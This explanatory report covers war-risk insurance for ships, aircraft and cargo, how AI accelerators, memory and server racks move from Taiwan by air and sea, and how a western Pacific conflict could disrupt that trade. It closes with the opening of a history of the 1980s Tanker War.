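# War-risk insurance, shipping disruption and the supply of AI hardware in a western Pacific conflict

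## How ships are insured against war

War-risk insurance covers ships, aircraft and cargo against loss from war, mines, seizure and similar dangers. Shipowners and traders buy it separately because ordinary marine policies exclude these losses. It costs little in peaceful waters, but when fighting starts, insurers can raise the price or cancel the cover within days. Few commercial ships will then enter the area without new terms of cover.

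In a western Pacific conflict, this arrangement would apply to the trade in AI hardware, meaning AI accelerators (the chips that train and run AI models), the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them, and the servers, racks and network equipment built around them. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and imports nearly all of its fuel. If there were fighting, a quarantine or a blockade around the island, shipping traffic could fall because cover became expensive, because insurers offered none, or because owners and crews feared missiles and mines whatever their policies covered. A subsidy can offset higher premiums, and a government can provide cover when insurers won't, but neither removes the physical danger to ships.

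### The policies on one voyage

Several insurance contracts cover a container ship and its cargo, and different parties hold them with different insurers. The shipowner buys hull and machinery insurance against physical damage to the ship from causes such as storms, fire and grounding. For liabilities such as crew injuries, cargo damage and oil spills, the shipowner joins a protection and indemnity club, a mutual insurer owned by its shipowner members. The owner of the goods buys cargo insurance. According to PropertyCasualty360's *What is War Risk Coverage* (2026), a ship is liable to the cargo owner only if the ship is at fault. If a missile sinks a ship that was not at fault, a buyer who had servers on board without war cover has no one to claim against.

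Ordinary marine policies exclude war in short, almost identical clauses. The standard hull clauses of 1 October 1983, which appear in the *Marine Insurance Bundle*, exclude loss from war, civil war and any hostile act by or against a belligerent power. They also exclude capture, seizure, arrest, restraint or detainment, and derelict mines, torpedoes and bombs. The broadest standard cargo policy, the Institute Cargo Clauses (A) of 1 January 2009, covers "all risks" but excludes nearly the same perils. Shipowners can insure against the excluded hull perils under the Institute War and Strikes Clauses, also of 1 October 1983, which list them in much the same words and add strikes, terrorism and confiscation. The clubs' standard liability cover also excludes war, but owners can buy a war extension. PropertyCasualty360 lists crew deaths, hostage-taking and pollution from an act of war among the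 things the extension pays for.

Insurers cover war separately because it is harder to price than ordinary marine risks. They can price groundings and engine fires from long records of unrelated accidents, but wars are rare, begin with somebody's decision, and can damage dozens of ships in a week. Separate cover also lets an insurer withdraw from war risk quickly while the ordinary hull policy runs to the end of its year.

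### Listed areas and the additional premium

An annual war policy covers a ship worldwide, except in waters listed by the Joint War Committee, a group of senior London underwriters from Lloyd's syndicates and insurance companies. With the help of security advisers, the committee lists places where ships face a higher risk of war, piracy or terrorism. It does not set prices, which underwriters and brokers negotiate.

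The Joint War Committee's *JWC Listed Areas* (2026), a circular of 29 July, lists the Persian Gulf, the Gulf of Oman, the Gulf of Aden and adjoining parts of the Indian Ocean, the Red Sea south of 25.5°N, much of the Black Sea, the Gulf of Guinea, and waters within 12 nautical miles of the coasts of countries including Israel, Libya, Russia and Venezuela. It includes nowhere in East Asia except Russia's Pacific ports. gCaptain's *London's Marine Insurers Widen Black Sea High Risk Zone* (2026) reported that the committee amended the list in the week of 14 September 2026 to require reporting across the whole Black Sea, although voyages inside the territorial waters of neighbouring countries still need no notification.

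A listed area stays open to ships, but the navigation clause in the owner's war policy restricts voyages there. The standard clause, JW2005/001A of 20 June 2005, appears in the Swedish Club's *List of Areas of Perceived Enhanced Risk* (2026). It bars the insured ship from entering, sailing for or deviating towards listed waters unless the underwriters agree. An owner who wants to make the voyage notifies the underwriters, who reply with terms and usually an additional premium. The owner then accepts, bargains or sends the ship elsewhere. If the ship goes in without agreement, the underwriters owe nothing for a loss during the breach unless the owner tells them as soon as practicable and agrees terms.

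The 2005 text softens this slightly by letting an owner who forgets to give prior notice keep the cover if the owner declares the breach. The Swedish Club, a marine insurer, removes that leniency for the most dangerous places. Its list of 13 March 2026 requires prior agreement for any call in Iran, Syria, Russia, Venezuela or the listed Black Sea waters.

The price follows a simple formula:

additional premium = rate × hull value, for one voyage or a fixed period, often seven days

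War-risk cover for a ship with a hull value of $100 million costs $250,000 at a rate of 0.25% and $1 million at 1%. If the premium covers seven days and a congested port holds the ship for ten, the owner may need a second period, which at 1% brings the total to $2 million. According to Argus Media's *War risk insurance and AWRP* (2026), brokers put the Gulf rate at 0.15–0.2% of hull value in the last week of February 2026 and at around 1% by 3 March. In September, gCaptain found that premiums were adding hundreds of thousands of dollars to every seven-day voyage in the Black Sea.

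The hull premium does not depend on what the ship carries, which matters for AI hardware. If the $100 million ship pays 1% to call at a dangerous port and handles 5,000 containers there, the premium is $200 a container. That is noticeable on a load of cheap plastics but trivial on a container of AI servers worth millions of dollars. The owner of the servers would also pay a war premium on the cargo, which would be larger because insurers charge it on the value of the goods, but a rate of 1% would add only 1% to the cost of the servers. Higher premiums alone are therefore unlikely to stop this trade. The more serious risks are that insurers stop quoting or ships stop coming.

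### Notice of cancellation and buy-back

A war policy usually runs for a year. If conditions change during that time, insurers can issue a notice of cancellation, either to add new waters to the listed areas or to end war cover altogether. The two uses have quite different consequences for the owner, but headlines about "cancelled" insurance often don't distinguish them.

A new list from the Joint War Committee applies to an existing policy only after the underwriters give notice. The current notice clause, JW2022/007A, dates from 18 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The leading underwriter emails the owner's broker on behalf of every insurer on the policy. The notice runs for seven days, or for 72 hours if the circumstances involve China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The period starts one working day after midnight on the day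 of issue, which gives the broker time to pass the notice on. When the notice expires, cover resumes automatically with the new areas written in, and an owner who has not replied is treated as having agreed. The ship stays insured everywhere else, but the owner must negotiate cover for the newly listed waters.

The process can take about two weeks. After the committee's circular of 29 July 2026, the Swedish Club's *War Risk Insurance 2026* gave notice on 31 July, and the amended areas took effect on 13 August. The process was faster in March 2026, when the Hong Kong Shipowners Association (2026) told its members that changes for the Gulf would apply after 72 hours instead of the usual seven days. The 72-hour rule would presumably also apply to a listing that followed Chinese action against Taiwan.

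When the waters around a port are added to the list, the owner of a ship already there has to decide quickly. Under the 2005 navigation clause, the ship's cover for those waters lapses at the end of the notice period unless the owner has notified the underwriters and agreed terms by then. The owner must therefore pay for continued cover, leave, or stay without insurance, even if the ship is only halfway through unloading.

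When insurers end war cover altogether, silence has the opposite effect. Under the Swedish Club's *Club Clauses for War Risk Insurance 2026*, either side may cancel on seven days' notice, and the underwriters agree to reinstate the cover if both sides settle a new premium or new conditions before the notice expires. This is the buy-back. If the owner does nothing, the cover ends. (The same clauses also terminate it at once, with no notice, if war breaks out between any of the five powers that the 72-hour rule names.)

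Insurers often send the cancellation and the new offer together. Mertens (2026), in *Notice of Cancellation and Reinstatement*, informed customers of West, a protection and indemnity club, that its reinsurers had cancelled and immediately reinstated their war cover for parts of the Indian Ocean, the Gulf of Aden and the Red Sea. West then gave its customers notice of the change, effective on 16 August.

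The buy-back is still only a promise to negotiate. The legal textbook *Marine Insurance* notes that insurers are generally free to decline war risks or accept them only at a high premium, and that they are likely to do so just when trade most needs the cover. Insurers have also become more selective about what they cover since the Gulf war. In *Geopolitics and war risk insurance*, Lau (2026), the head of a Hong Kong insurer, writes that assessing each voyage individually is the industry standard and that general cover in volatile waters is no longer guaranteed.

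### Reinsurance and ships in one place

How much war risk an insurer can take depends largely on reinsurance, which insurers buy to pass on part of their own risk. Reinsurers in turn buy their own protection, called retrocession. In Intelligent Insurer's *Marine accumulations stack up* (2026), Robert Stocker of the broker Willis Re illustrates these layers with an accident unrelated to war, the 2024 collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge after a container ship hit it. Insurers bear the first $500 million of the roughly $3 billion loss, reinsurers bear the next $700 million, and the retrocession market takes the rest. If reinsurers or retrocession providers withdraw from a war zone, the companies they protect must keep more of the risk or withdraw as well.

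West's notices are an example of the second response. The club changed its terms in August because its reinsurers had changed theirs. The same thing had happened in March 2026, when *Notice of Cancellation* (Mertens, 2026) gave customers 72 hours' warning about cover in the Gulf. The notices applied to charterers, to owners who pay a fixed premium, and to extensions outside the clubs' shared pool. They did not affect the club's core business, mutual cover, in which shipowner members insure one another. Many owners may not know which kind of cover they hold, and the broker Howden's *Strait of Hormuz* advises them to check.

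Reinsurers worry most about accumulation, meaning a large insured value in one place. Twenty ships worth $100 million each expose their insurers to a loss of $100 million from any one attack if they are scattered across the oceans, but to a loss of $2 billion from a single raid if they are moored in the same harbour. Insurers therefore cap the total they will cover in one location, and once they reach the cap, the next shipowner may be unable to get a quotation at any price. Stocker's current example is the Strait of Hormuz, where by the United Nations' count roughly 500 vessels with some 6,000 crew lay idle over the summer of 2026. Market sources told Insurance Day's *Reinsurers to reprice war risk as Hormuz stalemate continues* (2026) that insurers would pass reinsurers' charges on to shipowners. Large container ports also concentrate value, and a blockade that stopped ships from leaving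 would increase the concentration.

### Why ships without cover stop

An uninsured ship can physically sail into a war zone, and seldom does any law forbid it. Private contracts do most of the restraining.

For most owners, the main demand for insurance comes from banks, which lend with the ship as security. A typical loan agreement requires the owner to keep hull, war and liability cover in force and lets the lender demand repayment if it lapses. The 2022 notice clause adds a working day before the notice period begins, partly to give brokers time to reach mortgagees, the lenders with a claim on the ship. An owner who owes $60 million on a $100 million ship and sends it out uninsured could lose the ship and still owe the debt.

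Charters, the contracts by which traders and container lines hire ships, can also keep ships out of a war zone. According to Howden, most charters under English law contain a war-risks clause, often a standard form from the shipping association BIMCO (CONWARTIME for hire over a period, VOYWAR for a single voyage). These forms let an owner refuse to send a ship into an area where the owner or master reasonably judges that it may be exposed to war risks. An owner with full insurance cover may still refuse, although refusing on the wrong grounds can be expensive.

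The right has limits, and an owner who accepted a dangerous route when signing may be held to it. According to Insurance Day's *Hormuz crisis exposes shortcomings in war risk clauses amid unprecedented conflict*, charters restrict owners' ability to avoid war zones, which could lead to disputes in the long term. A voyage from St Petersburg to Singapore in 2010 shows how charter terms and insurance work together. According to the earlier judgment in *Herculito Maritime v Gunvor International*, the charter had a long war-risks clause that allowed the owners to cancel in some circumstances. The ship went ahead, with an additional premium for up to 14 days in listed areas including the Gulf of Aden. Somali pirates seized it there on 30 October and released it on 26 August 2011 for a ransom of $7.7 million, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Herculito Maritime Ltd and others v Gunvor International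 BV and others*.

Losing hull war cover does not by itself shut a ship out of port. Many states admit a ship only with proof that someone will pay for a spill or a wreck. The Bunkers Convention of 2001, for instance, requires ships above 1,000 gross tonnage to carry a certificate of insurance against pollution from their fuel. But that certificate concerns liability and usually comes from the ship's club.

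Crews may be able to refuse to enter a war zone even if the ship is insured. The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 includes guidance that seafarers who do not consent to go should be able to return home at the shipowner's expense, and many union agreements give crews a firm right to refuse. In early March 2026 the Lloyd's Market Association said that underwriters were offering cover for the Strait of Hormuz. Bloomberg Law's *War Insurance Available for Ships Crossing Hormuz, LMA Says* (2026) presented this as a sign that safety was the main thing keeping ships out.

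### Where cargo war cover ends

Ordinary cargo insurance covers goods from door to door. Under the 2009 clauses, it begins when someone first moves the goods in the warehouse for loading and ends when they are unloaded at the final warehouse, or 60 days after discharge from the ship if that comes sooner. Cargo war cover is much narrower. Under the *Institute War Clauses (Cargo)* (2009), still the standard text, it begins only when the goods are on board the ship and ends when they come off at the final port, or 15 days after the ship arrives there if that comes sooner. The air cargo version from the same year, which TT Club's *Institute Cargo Clauses* reprints, applies the same rule to aircraft.

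Insurers exclude war damage on land from marine policies because goods accumulate in port sheds and warehouses, where one raid could destroy thousands of consignments. There are few exceptions. Goods on a barge between ship and shore are covered against mines and derelict torpedoes, and goods changing ships at an intermediate port stay covered for up to 15 days.

When a pallet of AI accelerators travels from a Taiwanese factory to an American data centre, the standard war clauses insure it only while it is aboard the aircraft. They do not cover it in the factory, on the truck, in the cargo terminal awaiting a delayed flight, or in the warehouse at the other end. A company that wants protection against a missile strike in those places needs another kind of policy, such as political violence insurance, from insurers who face the same concentration of value around the same few factories.

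Even while cargo is on board, the insurance covers only physical loss or damage and some kinds of seizure. The clauses exclude losses caused by delay and claims based on the failure of the voyage itself. If servers arrive intact but three months late, the insurer pays nothing, whatever the delay cost the buyer. Seizure is covered only if it arises from war, civil strife or a hostile act, so the insurance would probably not cover a container impounded by customs in peacetime.

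Rerouting can leave further gaps in cover. If a carrier ends the voyage early and lands the goods at another port, the war clauses treat that port as the final one, and cover stops on discharge. It can resume when the goods are loaded onto another ship, but only if their owner has notified the insurers and paid any extra premium. The ordinary cargo policy does not pay to forward the goods when war cuts the voyage short, because it reimburses forwarding costs only if an insured risk caused the interruption. Some traders negotiate wider terms. In Intelligent Insurer's *Claims for delays* (2026), Tom Perkins of the claims firm W K Webster reports hundreds of recent claims for rerouting costs and says that payment depends entirely on the policy wording. Perkins also expects some owners to abandon cargo that costs more to deliver than it is worth. This is a much greater risk for cheap industrial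 materials than for accelerators.

### Blocking and trapping

If a conflict closes the only way out of a port or gulf, shipowners may lose the use of undamaged vessels inside for months. Under blocking and trapping cover, the insurer treats a trapped ship as a total loss after a waiting period, usually six or twelve months according to PropertyCasualty360, and pays its full insured value.

The waiting period varies with the policy. Under the 1983 hull war clauses, an owner who has lost the free use of a ship through seizure or detainment must wait twelve continuous months before claiming. Pirates held the St Petersburg ship for 300 days, about two months short of that. The Nordic Marine Insurance Plan, the standard terms in Scandinavia, has a specific rule for ships that cannot leave "a port or a similar limited area", which also requires twelve months. According to the law firm Thommessen's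 *Strait of Hormuz and the Persian Gulf*, a ship that cannot get in is not trapped. On that reading, the cover would help the owners of ships caught in Kaohsiung or Taichung during a blockade of Taiwan, but not the owners of ships waiting outside.

Lawyers can also argue about whether a ship is trapped. A strait may be legally open while few masters dare to use it, or a handful of ships may get through while hundreds stay put. According to Hill Dickinson's *Strait of Hormuz*, there is a reasonable basis for treating ships there as blocked and trapped despite the uncertainty about the strait's status. But Stocker reports that the word "trapped" has proved contentious, and Insurance Day expects insurers to ask whether the ceasefire of June 2026 affected the claims. The 1983 clauses also exclude arrest or detainment under quarantine regulations or because of customs or trading rules, so owners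 could have a weak claim if a government held their ships through inspections and paperwork.

Trapping can also produce many claims at once, because ships caught on the same day reach the end of their waiting period on the same day. If 500 ships averaged $50 million each, claims for all of them would total $25 billion, even if none had been hit. The prospect seems remote in the first week of a conflict, and an insurance specialist told S&P Global in March 2026 that it was at the back of most underwriters' minds. It becomes more pressing with each month the ships remain trapped. Owners of undamaged cargo on the same ships cannot claim however long the wait, because their standard war clauses exclude both the delay and the failed voyage.

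## How AI hardware and the materials for making chips travel

Finished AI hardware mostly leaves Asia by air. Ships bring Taiwan the fuel, chemicals and heavy equipment that its factories need, and they carry some of the bulkier parts of data centres. A conflict would therefore affect the trade through both the aviation and marine insurance markets. Deliveries of accelerators would end within days if flights stopped, but the factories could keep running without ships until their fuel and materials ran low.

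### The shares by air and by sea

The airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), measured the split in March 2026. IATA announced that aircraft had carried more than two thirds of AI-related trade by value in 2025. These goods made up 53.5% of the value of everything that went by air but only 7% of its volume. The full report, IATA's *Air Cargo, Trade, and Economic Growth in 2025*, measures that volume in kilograms, so the two shares give a comparison of value by weight:

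(53.5 ÷ 7) ÷ (46.5 ÷ 93) ≈ 15

A kilogram of AI-related goods was worth about 15 times as much as a kilogram of other air cargo. Aircraft carried 0.8% of the weight of all trade in IATA's sample and 29.5% of its value, while ships carried 87.1% of the weight and 44.4% of the value. A kilogram of air cargo was therefore worth about 72 times as much as a kilogram of sea cargo.

Aircraft carry more than 99% of the trade in memory chips, 68% of the trade in data storage units and 56% of the trade in servers. The share for servers is lower probably partly because trucks carry some of them from Mexican factories to the United States.

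The sample covers 42 countries that account for 37% of world trade. IATA's category of AI-related goods, worth almost $4 trillion in 2025, is broad and includes memory chips that may end up in phones or laptops, so the figures describe computing electronics in general. Accelerators and complete AI servers are worth more per kilogram than most of the category, so the share of them shipped by air is probably higher.

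### From wafer to data centre

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a blank disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, often from a Japanese supplier. The blank wafer weighs about 130 grams and costs about $100, so it can travel by sea or air. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and most other accelerator designers, spends about three months building circuits on it. A finished 3-nanometre wafer sells for roughly $20,000, or about $150,000 a kilogram. TSMC usually sends it by truck to a packaging plant elsewhere in Taiwan, so finished wafers seldom reach a port or an airport.

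The high-bandwidth memory comes mostly from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and arrives by air. A single stack weighs about a fifth of a gram and sells for several hundred dollars, which puts the bare chips above $1 million a kilogram, although their trays and boxes weigh much more than the chips. Large volumes of high-value memory enter Taiwan through its main international airport, according to Chuang's *AI boom fuels cargo surge at Taoyuan Airport's free trade zone*. In STAT Times' *Is AI boom redrawing the global air freight map?*, Dimerco, a Taiwanese freight forwarder (a company that books cargo space for exporters), reported significant growth on the route from South Korea to Taiwan. South Korea's chip exports reached $62.98 billion in November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*, more than three times the figure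 a year earlier, though higher prices explain part of the rise. A halt to flights would therefore cut off Taiwan's supply of memory as well as its exports of the finished product.

At the packaging plant, TSMC mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main version is CoWoS. The packaged chip then goes onto a module or card. A card that weighs a kilogram or two and sells for around $30,000 is worth $15,000 to $30,000 a kilogram.

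Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the accelerators into servers and racks in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and, increasingly, Southeast Asia. The Standard (2026) lists Vietnam, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore as growing centres for assembling AI servers bound for North America and Europe. Kathy Liu, a vice president at Dimerco, describes the shift as "diversification rather than relocation". Assembly abroad shortens the last leg, and a server from Mexico can reach Texas by truck, but its accelerators still have to leave Taiwan by air first.

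Dimerco sends accelerators, control systems and complete racks by air, and cabling and empty racks by sea. According to Liu, a fully equipped rack costs close to $4 million. It weighs about 1.4 tonnes, or perhaps two tonnes in its crate, so it is worth $2,000 to $3,000 a kilogram. Dimerco recently moved 320 server racks on a tight schedule and needed the main decks of several Boeing 747 freighters. Thirty fully equipped racks on one aircraft would be worth about $120 million, and the limit on how much insurers will cover in one place applies to an aircraft just as it does to a harbour.

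Freight costs little by comparison. The Taiwanese journalist 張 (2026), in *今年空運出口貨年增14% AI大廠Q4估大量出貨、但須克服缺料問題*, reported August rates of NT$220–250 a kilogram to the American west coast and NT$230–260 to the east coast, plus a fuel surcharge of NT$49. That is $8–10 a kilogram, or less than $20,000 for a two-tonne crate, about half a percent of the price of the rack. A 1% war premium on the cargo would add $40,000, more than twice the cost of the flight, but Liu estimates that delaying a data centre's launch by two days can mean millions in lost opportunity.

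The values in this table are orders of magnitude, worked out from typical prices and weights.

| What moves | Usual journey | Transport | Rough value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank silicon wafers | Japan to Taiwan | Sea or air | Under $1,000 |
| Finished 3-nanometre wafers | Within Taiwan | Truck | $150,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory, without packing | South Korea to Taiwan | Air | Over $1 million |
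| Accelerator cards | Taiwan to server factories | Truck or air | $15,000–30,000 |
| Complete AI racks | Taiwan, Southeast Asia or Mexico to data centres | Air, or truck from Mexico | $2,000–3,000 |
| Large transformers | Factory to data centre or chip plant | Mostly sea | $10–30 |
| LNG | Gas exporters to Taiwan | Sea | About $1 |

### Taiwan's exports and the space on aircraft

Taiwan exported a record $96.76 billion of goods in October 2026, 58.9% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). Information, communication and audio-video products, which include servers, accounted for $47.60 billion and electronic components for $32.68 billion, together 83% of the total. The United States bought 34%. Exports from January to October came to $758.29 billion, up 47.7%.

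Most of the technology leaves through Taoyuan, the international airport outside Taipei. It handled 2.50 million tonnes of cargo in 2025, making it the world's ninth-busiest cargo airport in a ranking published by Cargo Newswire. From January to July 2026 it handled 1,550,907 tonnes, 10.4% more than in the same period of 2025. Exports rose 19.4% to 452,736 tonnes, while transfer cargo fell 2.6%. 張 also reported that exports reached a record 71,262 tonnes in July, including 24,500 tonnes to the United States. That month's exports averaged about 2,300 tonnes a day, or roughly twenty fully loaded 747 freighters, although passenger aircraft carry some of the cargo.

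The air routes that carry AI hardware have little spare cargo space. Dimerco reported that about 90% of cargo space was in use on flights from Asia to the United States, and in July it said AI and semiconductor shipments had filled the Taipei hub. *AI and Semiconductor Demand Keeps Taiwan Air Cargo Capacity Tight* (Cargo Newswire, 2026) listed Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore as the region's tightest markets in September. The other four would have to take on extra cargo if Taiwanese exporters rerouted their goods. EVA Air, one of Taiwan's two main cargo carriers, told Bloomberg that goods related to AI servers made up 40–50% of its air freight between Taiwan and the United States. The summary in *AI晶片熱潮助攻 台韓航空貨運營收衝三年新高* (何, 2026) adds that the airline plans to buy three more freighters by 2028. New aircraft arrive too slowly to help in a sudden crisis.

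Airlines worldwide filled only 49.2% of their cargo capacity in October 2026, according to the IATA figures in ATC News' *Air Cargo Demand Up 4.6% in October* (2026). The average includes half-empty return flights and passenger aircraft on routes with little freight, so aircraft from Taipei to Los Angeles could still be full. Demand between Asia and North America was 13.7% higher than a year earlier, the sixth month of double-digit growth, while capacity worldwide rose by 0.3%.

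Some forwarders were less optimistic. In September, *台幣升值吃掉航空貨運承攬業獲利 9月未現旺季行情已有包機解約* (張, 2026) quoted an executive at a large Taiwanese forwarder who had seen volumes slip since August. Some companies had cancelled charter flights, although this typically costs them half the fee. Dimerco also has an interest in urging customers to book early. The market may therefore have loosened since the summer, but a month of weaker demand would free only a little of the space exporters would need if part of the fleet stopped flying to Taiwan.

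### What has to come by sea

Taiwan's fuel is too heavy to import by air. A large tanker holds about 70,000 tonnes of LNG, roughly as much as all the cargo that Taoyuan airport exported in July, its record month. Taiwan imports more than 20 million tonnes of LNG a year, so a tanker has to arrive almost every day. Taiwan generates nearly half its electricity from this gas, and its coal and crude oil also come by sea. The island can store only days' worth of gas, and the blockade scenarios depend largely on that limit.

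War premiums add proportionally more to the cost of fuel than to the cost of servers. An additional premium of 1% on an LNG tanker worth $250 million is $2.5 million. The tanker's cargo, at $800 a tonne, is worth $56 million, so the premium adds about 4.5% to the cost of the gas. Taiwan would pay that to keep its electricity on. The physical danger to the tankers, which are large, slow and few, would be much harder to overcome.

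Chip factories also use thousands of tonnes of sulphuric acid, hydrogen peroxide, solvents and other liquids. Taiwanese plants make some of them, partly from imported raw materials, and ships bring others in tank containers. Airlines will accept small consignments of many hazardous chemicals, but safety rules and cost prevent flying them in bulk. Factories extract nitrogen, oxygen and argon from the air on site, which requires electricity but no shipping. Helium has to come from abroad in insulated containers, and the Hormuz closure of 2026 interrupted that supply along with Gulf LNG. Factories could switch to air freight for high-value materials they use in small amounts, such as photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings that define a chip's circuits), for as long as aircraft were flying.

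Chipmaking machines can also go by air, even when they weigh many tonnes. At the end of 2025, DHL and Korean Air flew about 180 tonnes of semiconductor equipment from Amsterdam to Kitakyushu in Japan, with controls on temperature, humidity and vibration. The largest power transformers can weigh several hundred tonnes, too much for a 747 freighter, which carries little more than a hundred. Smaller ones sometimes go by air when they are needed urgently for a data centre. 何 reports growing air shipments of transformers for data centres, while STAT Times describes oversized equipment moving by ocean. Both accounts could be right if lighter, urgently needed units go by air and the rest go by sea.

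The same split affects data centres in other countries. A conflict that diverted container ships around the western Pacific could delay the chillers and transformers for an American site whose accelerators had already arrived by air. The accelerators would then sit in a warehouse, where standard cargo war cover does not apply, until a site could power and cool them.

### War cover for aircraft and air cargo

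Airlines also buy war cover separately. Their ordinary "all risks" hull policy and their liability policy both exclude war, hijacking and confiscation, usually through a standard London clause, AVN48B. Other insurers cover the aircraft against those dangers under a hull war policy. The liability insurers restore most of the cover for passengers and people on the ground through an extension, AVN52E.

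Insurers can usually cancel either kind of war cover, or change its price or geographical limits, on seven days' notice. On 17 September 2001, six days after the attacks on New York and Washington, they gave notice worldwide on war liability cover, and governments had to step in to keep airlines flying. As in marine policies, a five-powers clause ends both kinds of cover automatically, for example if war breaks out between China and the United States. An aircraft already in the air normally stays covered until it lands.

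Airlines have less freedom than shipowners to operate without war-risk insurance. European Union rules require every airline that uses EU airports to hold liability insurance that covers war and terrorism. Leasing companies own about half of the world's airliners, and their contracts require hull war cover. If insurers excluded Taiwan, most foreign airlines would therefore stop flying there when the notice period ended, even if their crews were willing to go.

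Insurers can also cancel war cover on air cargo, usually on seven days' notice, but cancellation doesn't affect cover that has already begun. Cover begins only once the cargo is on board, so accelerators already in the air when the notice expires stay insured, while those still waiting for a flight have no war cover. Exporters would have a strong reason to ship everything they could during those seven days, just as airlines were deciding whether to keep flying to the region.

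Governments can stop flights regardless of what insurers do. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state controls the airspace over its territory, and Ukraine closed its airspace to civil aircraft on the day Russia invaded in February 2022. A national regulator can also forbid its airlines to enter foreign airspace. No state has the right to close the airspace over the open sea, but a government can announce live firing there, and airlines must then judge the danger themselves. When China did this around Taiwan in August 2022, Korean Air and Asiana cancelled flights to Taipei, and other airlines changed their routes. The airlines took hours to decide, much less than an insurer's notice period.

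The war in the Gulf is the most recent evidence of how quickly air cargo capacity can fall. In April 2026, two months into the war, Middle Eastern airlines offered 22.9% less cargo capacity than a year earlier and carried 18.2% less cargo, according to IATA (2026). The figures do not separate the effects of closed airspace, fuel shortages and insurance, but the remaining flights were fuller than before, so customers still wanted the space. In October, cargo between Europe and the Middle East was still down 17.9%, while cargo between Europe and Asia had grown by 2.7%. Airlines could fly Asian goods to Europe on routes that avoided the Gulf, but goods flown from Taoyuan have to pass through the airspace around Taiwan.

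### The aircraft left in Russia

Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested aviation war cover more severely than any event since 2001. In February 2022, Russian airlines were flying more than 500 aircraft leased from foreign companies. EU sanctions gave European lessors until 28 March to end the leases, and war insurers began sending notices that removed Russia from their cover. On 10 March, before most lessors could recover anything, Russia banned the export of aircraft, and within days a new law let the airlines register the leased aircraft in Russia. More than 400 aircraft, worth about $10 billion, remained there.

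The lessors then had to establish which insurers owed them money. Their "all risks" policies covered theft and had high limits, while their war policies covered confiscation and restraint by a government but capped the total payout. AerCap, the largest lessor, claimed about $3.5 billion under its "all risks" policy but could recover at most $1.2 billion under its war policy. The "all risks" insurers argued that the Russian state had taken the aircraft, and the war insurers argued that the airlines had simply kept them.

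In June 2025, in the main English case, the High Court in London held that the aircraft were lost on 10 March 2022 because of the Russian government's order, so the war insurers had to pay. AerCap won about $1.035 billion, far less than it would have received under the other policy. The judge also accepted a marine insurance principle called the "grip of the peril". If an insured danger already has hold of the property when cover ends, and the loss later becomes permanent, the insurer still pays. An insurer therefore cannot avoid paying by cancelling cover after an aircraft is trapped. Other lessors sued in Ireland and the United States, and many settled before judgment. Some lessors recovered money from Russian insurers instead, including AerCap, which received $645 million in 2023 for 17 aircraft and several engines.

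The lessors waited more than three years for that judgment, and the payout did not return any aircraft to service. Insurers and lessors therefore have strong reason to act sooner next time. In a Taiwan crisis they would probably press airlines to move leased aircraft off the island at the first warning, which would remove cargo space before any airspace closed.

### Chips from outside Taiwan, and stocks in hand

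Very little of the supply chain can continue without Taiwan. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in 2022 and South Korea had the other 31%. They expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47% by 2032 and the American share to rise from almost nothing to 28%. Production of AI accelerators is now more concentrated than these figures suggest, because TSMC makes nearly all of the leading designs and moving a chip to Samsung or Intel requires months of rework.

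TSMC's plant in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer made there for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. TSMC designed the first phase to make about 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. The company's total capacity is around 16 million a year, though much of that is older technology. TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production in Arizona in 2027. It has announced that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond will be there once it finishes all the planned plants, which will take years.

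Packaging is a tighter constraint. TSMC built its CoWoS packaging lines in Taiwan, so accelerator wafers from Arizona have had to cross the Pacific by air. The American company Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona but plans to start production only in early 2028. Intel has a rival method, with lines in New Mexico and Malaysia, and Amkor has other lines in South Korea. Each alternative would need a package designed for its own process. Until one of them can handle the volume, a closure of Taiwan's airspace would also hold up wafers made in America.

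Buyers could draw on their stocks of AI hardware, but they publish almost nothing about them. Cloud companies report their spending on equipment but not how many accelerators they have in storage. Nvidia, the largest supplier, reported inventories of $19.8 billion at the end of October 2025, equal to about four months of its cost of sales. That figure includes raw materials and half-finished chips, with much of this stock in Taiwan, so finished products outside Taiwan would have lasted less than four months. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power, so some buyers had unplanned reserves.

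Building a larger stock of AI hardware has been difficult in 2026. Korean Air's head of cargo told Reuters that orders for advanced memory and processors stretched two to three years ahead and that demand still exceeded supply, according to The Standard. Taiwanese forwarders reported shortages of memory, packaging and several specialised materials in August. Dimerco uses hubs in Singapore and San Francisco to deliver equipment in the order in which a data centre installs it, so there is little reason to hold stock for more than the next few stages of a project. In a conflict, the accelerators already in data centres would keep running, but buyers would have few new ones to add once the shipments in transit had arrived.

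## The Tanker War in the Persian Gulf, 1984–1988

During the Iran–Iraq War of 1980 to 1988, both countries attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. Time describes this campaign, the Tanker War, as the most sustained attack on merchant shipping since the Second World War. At times, a week's war-risk cover at the most dangerous port cost several percent of a ship's value, but insurers kept selling it and most of the Gulf's oil kept moving.

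### The attacks

Iran destroyed Iraq's oil terminal early in the war, and Iraq then exported its oil by pipeline, while all of Iran's oil went by sea. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tanker War* (1988), Iraq began attacking ships that served Iranian ports in 1981, to cut the revenue that paid for Iran's war effort. In March 1984 it extended the attacks to tankers around Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, in the northern Gulf. Iran had no Iraqi tankers to attack in return, so two months later it started attacking neutral ships that traded with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which supported Iraq.

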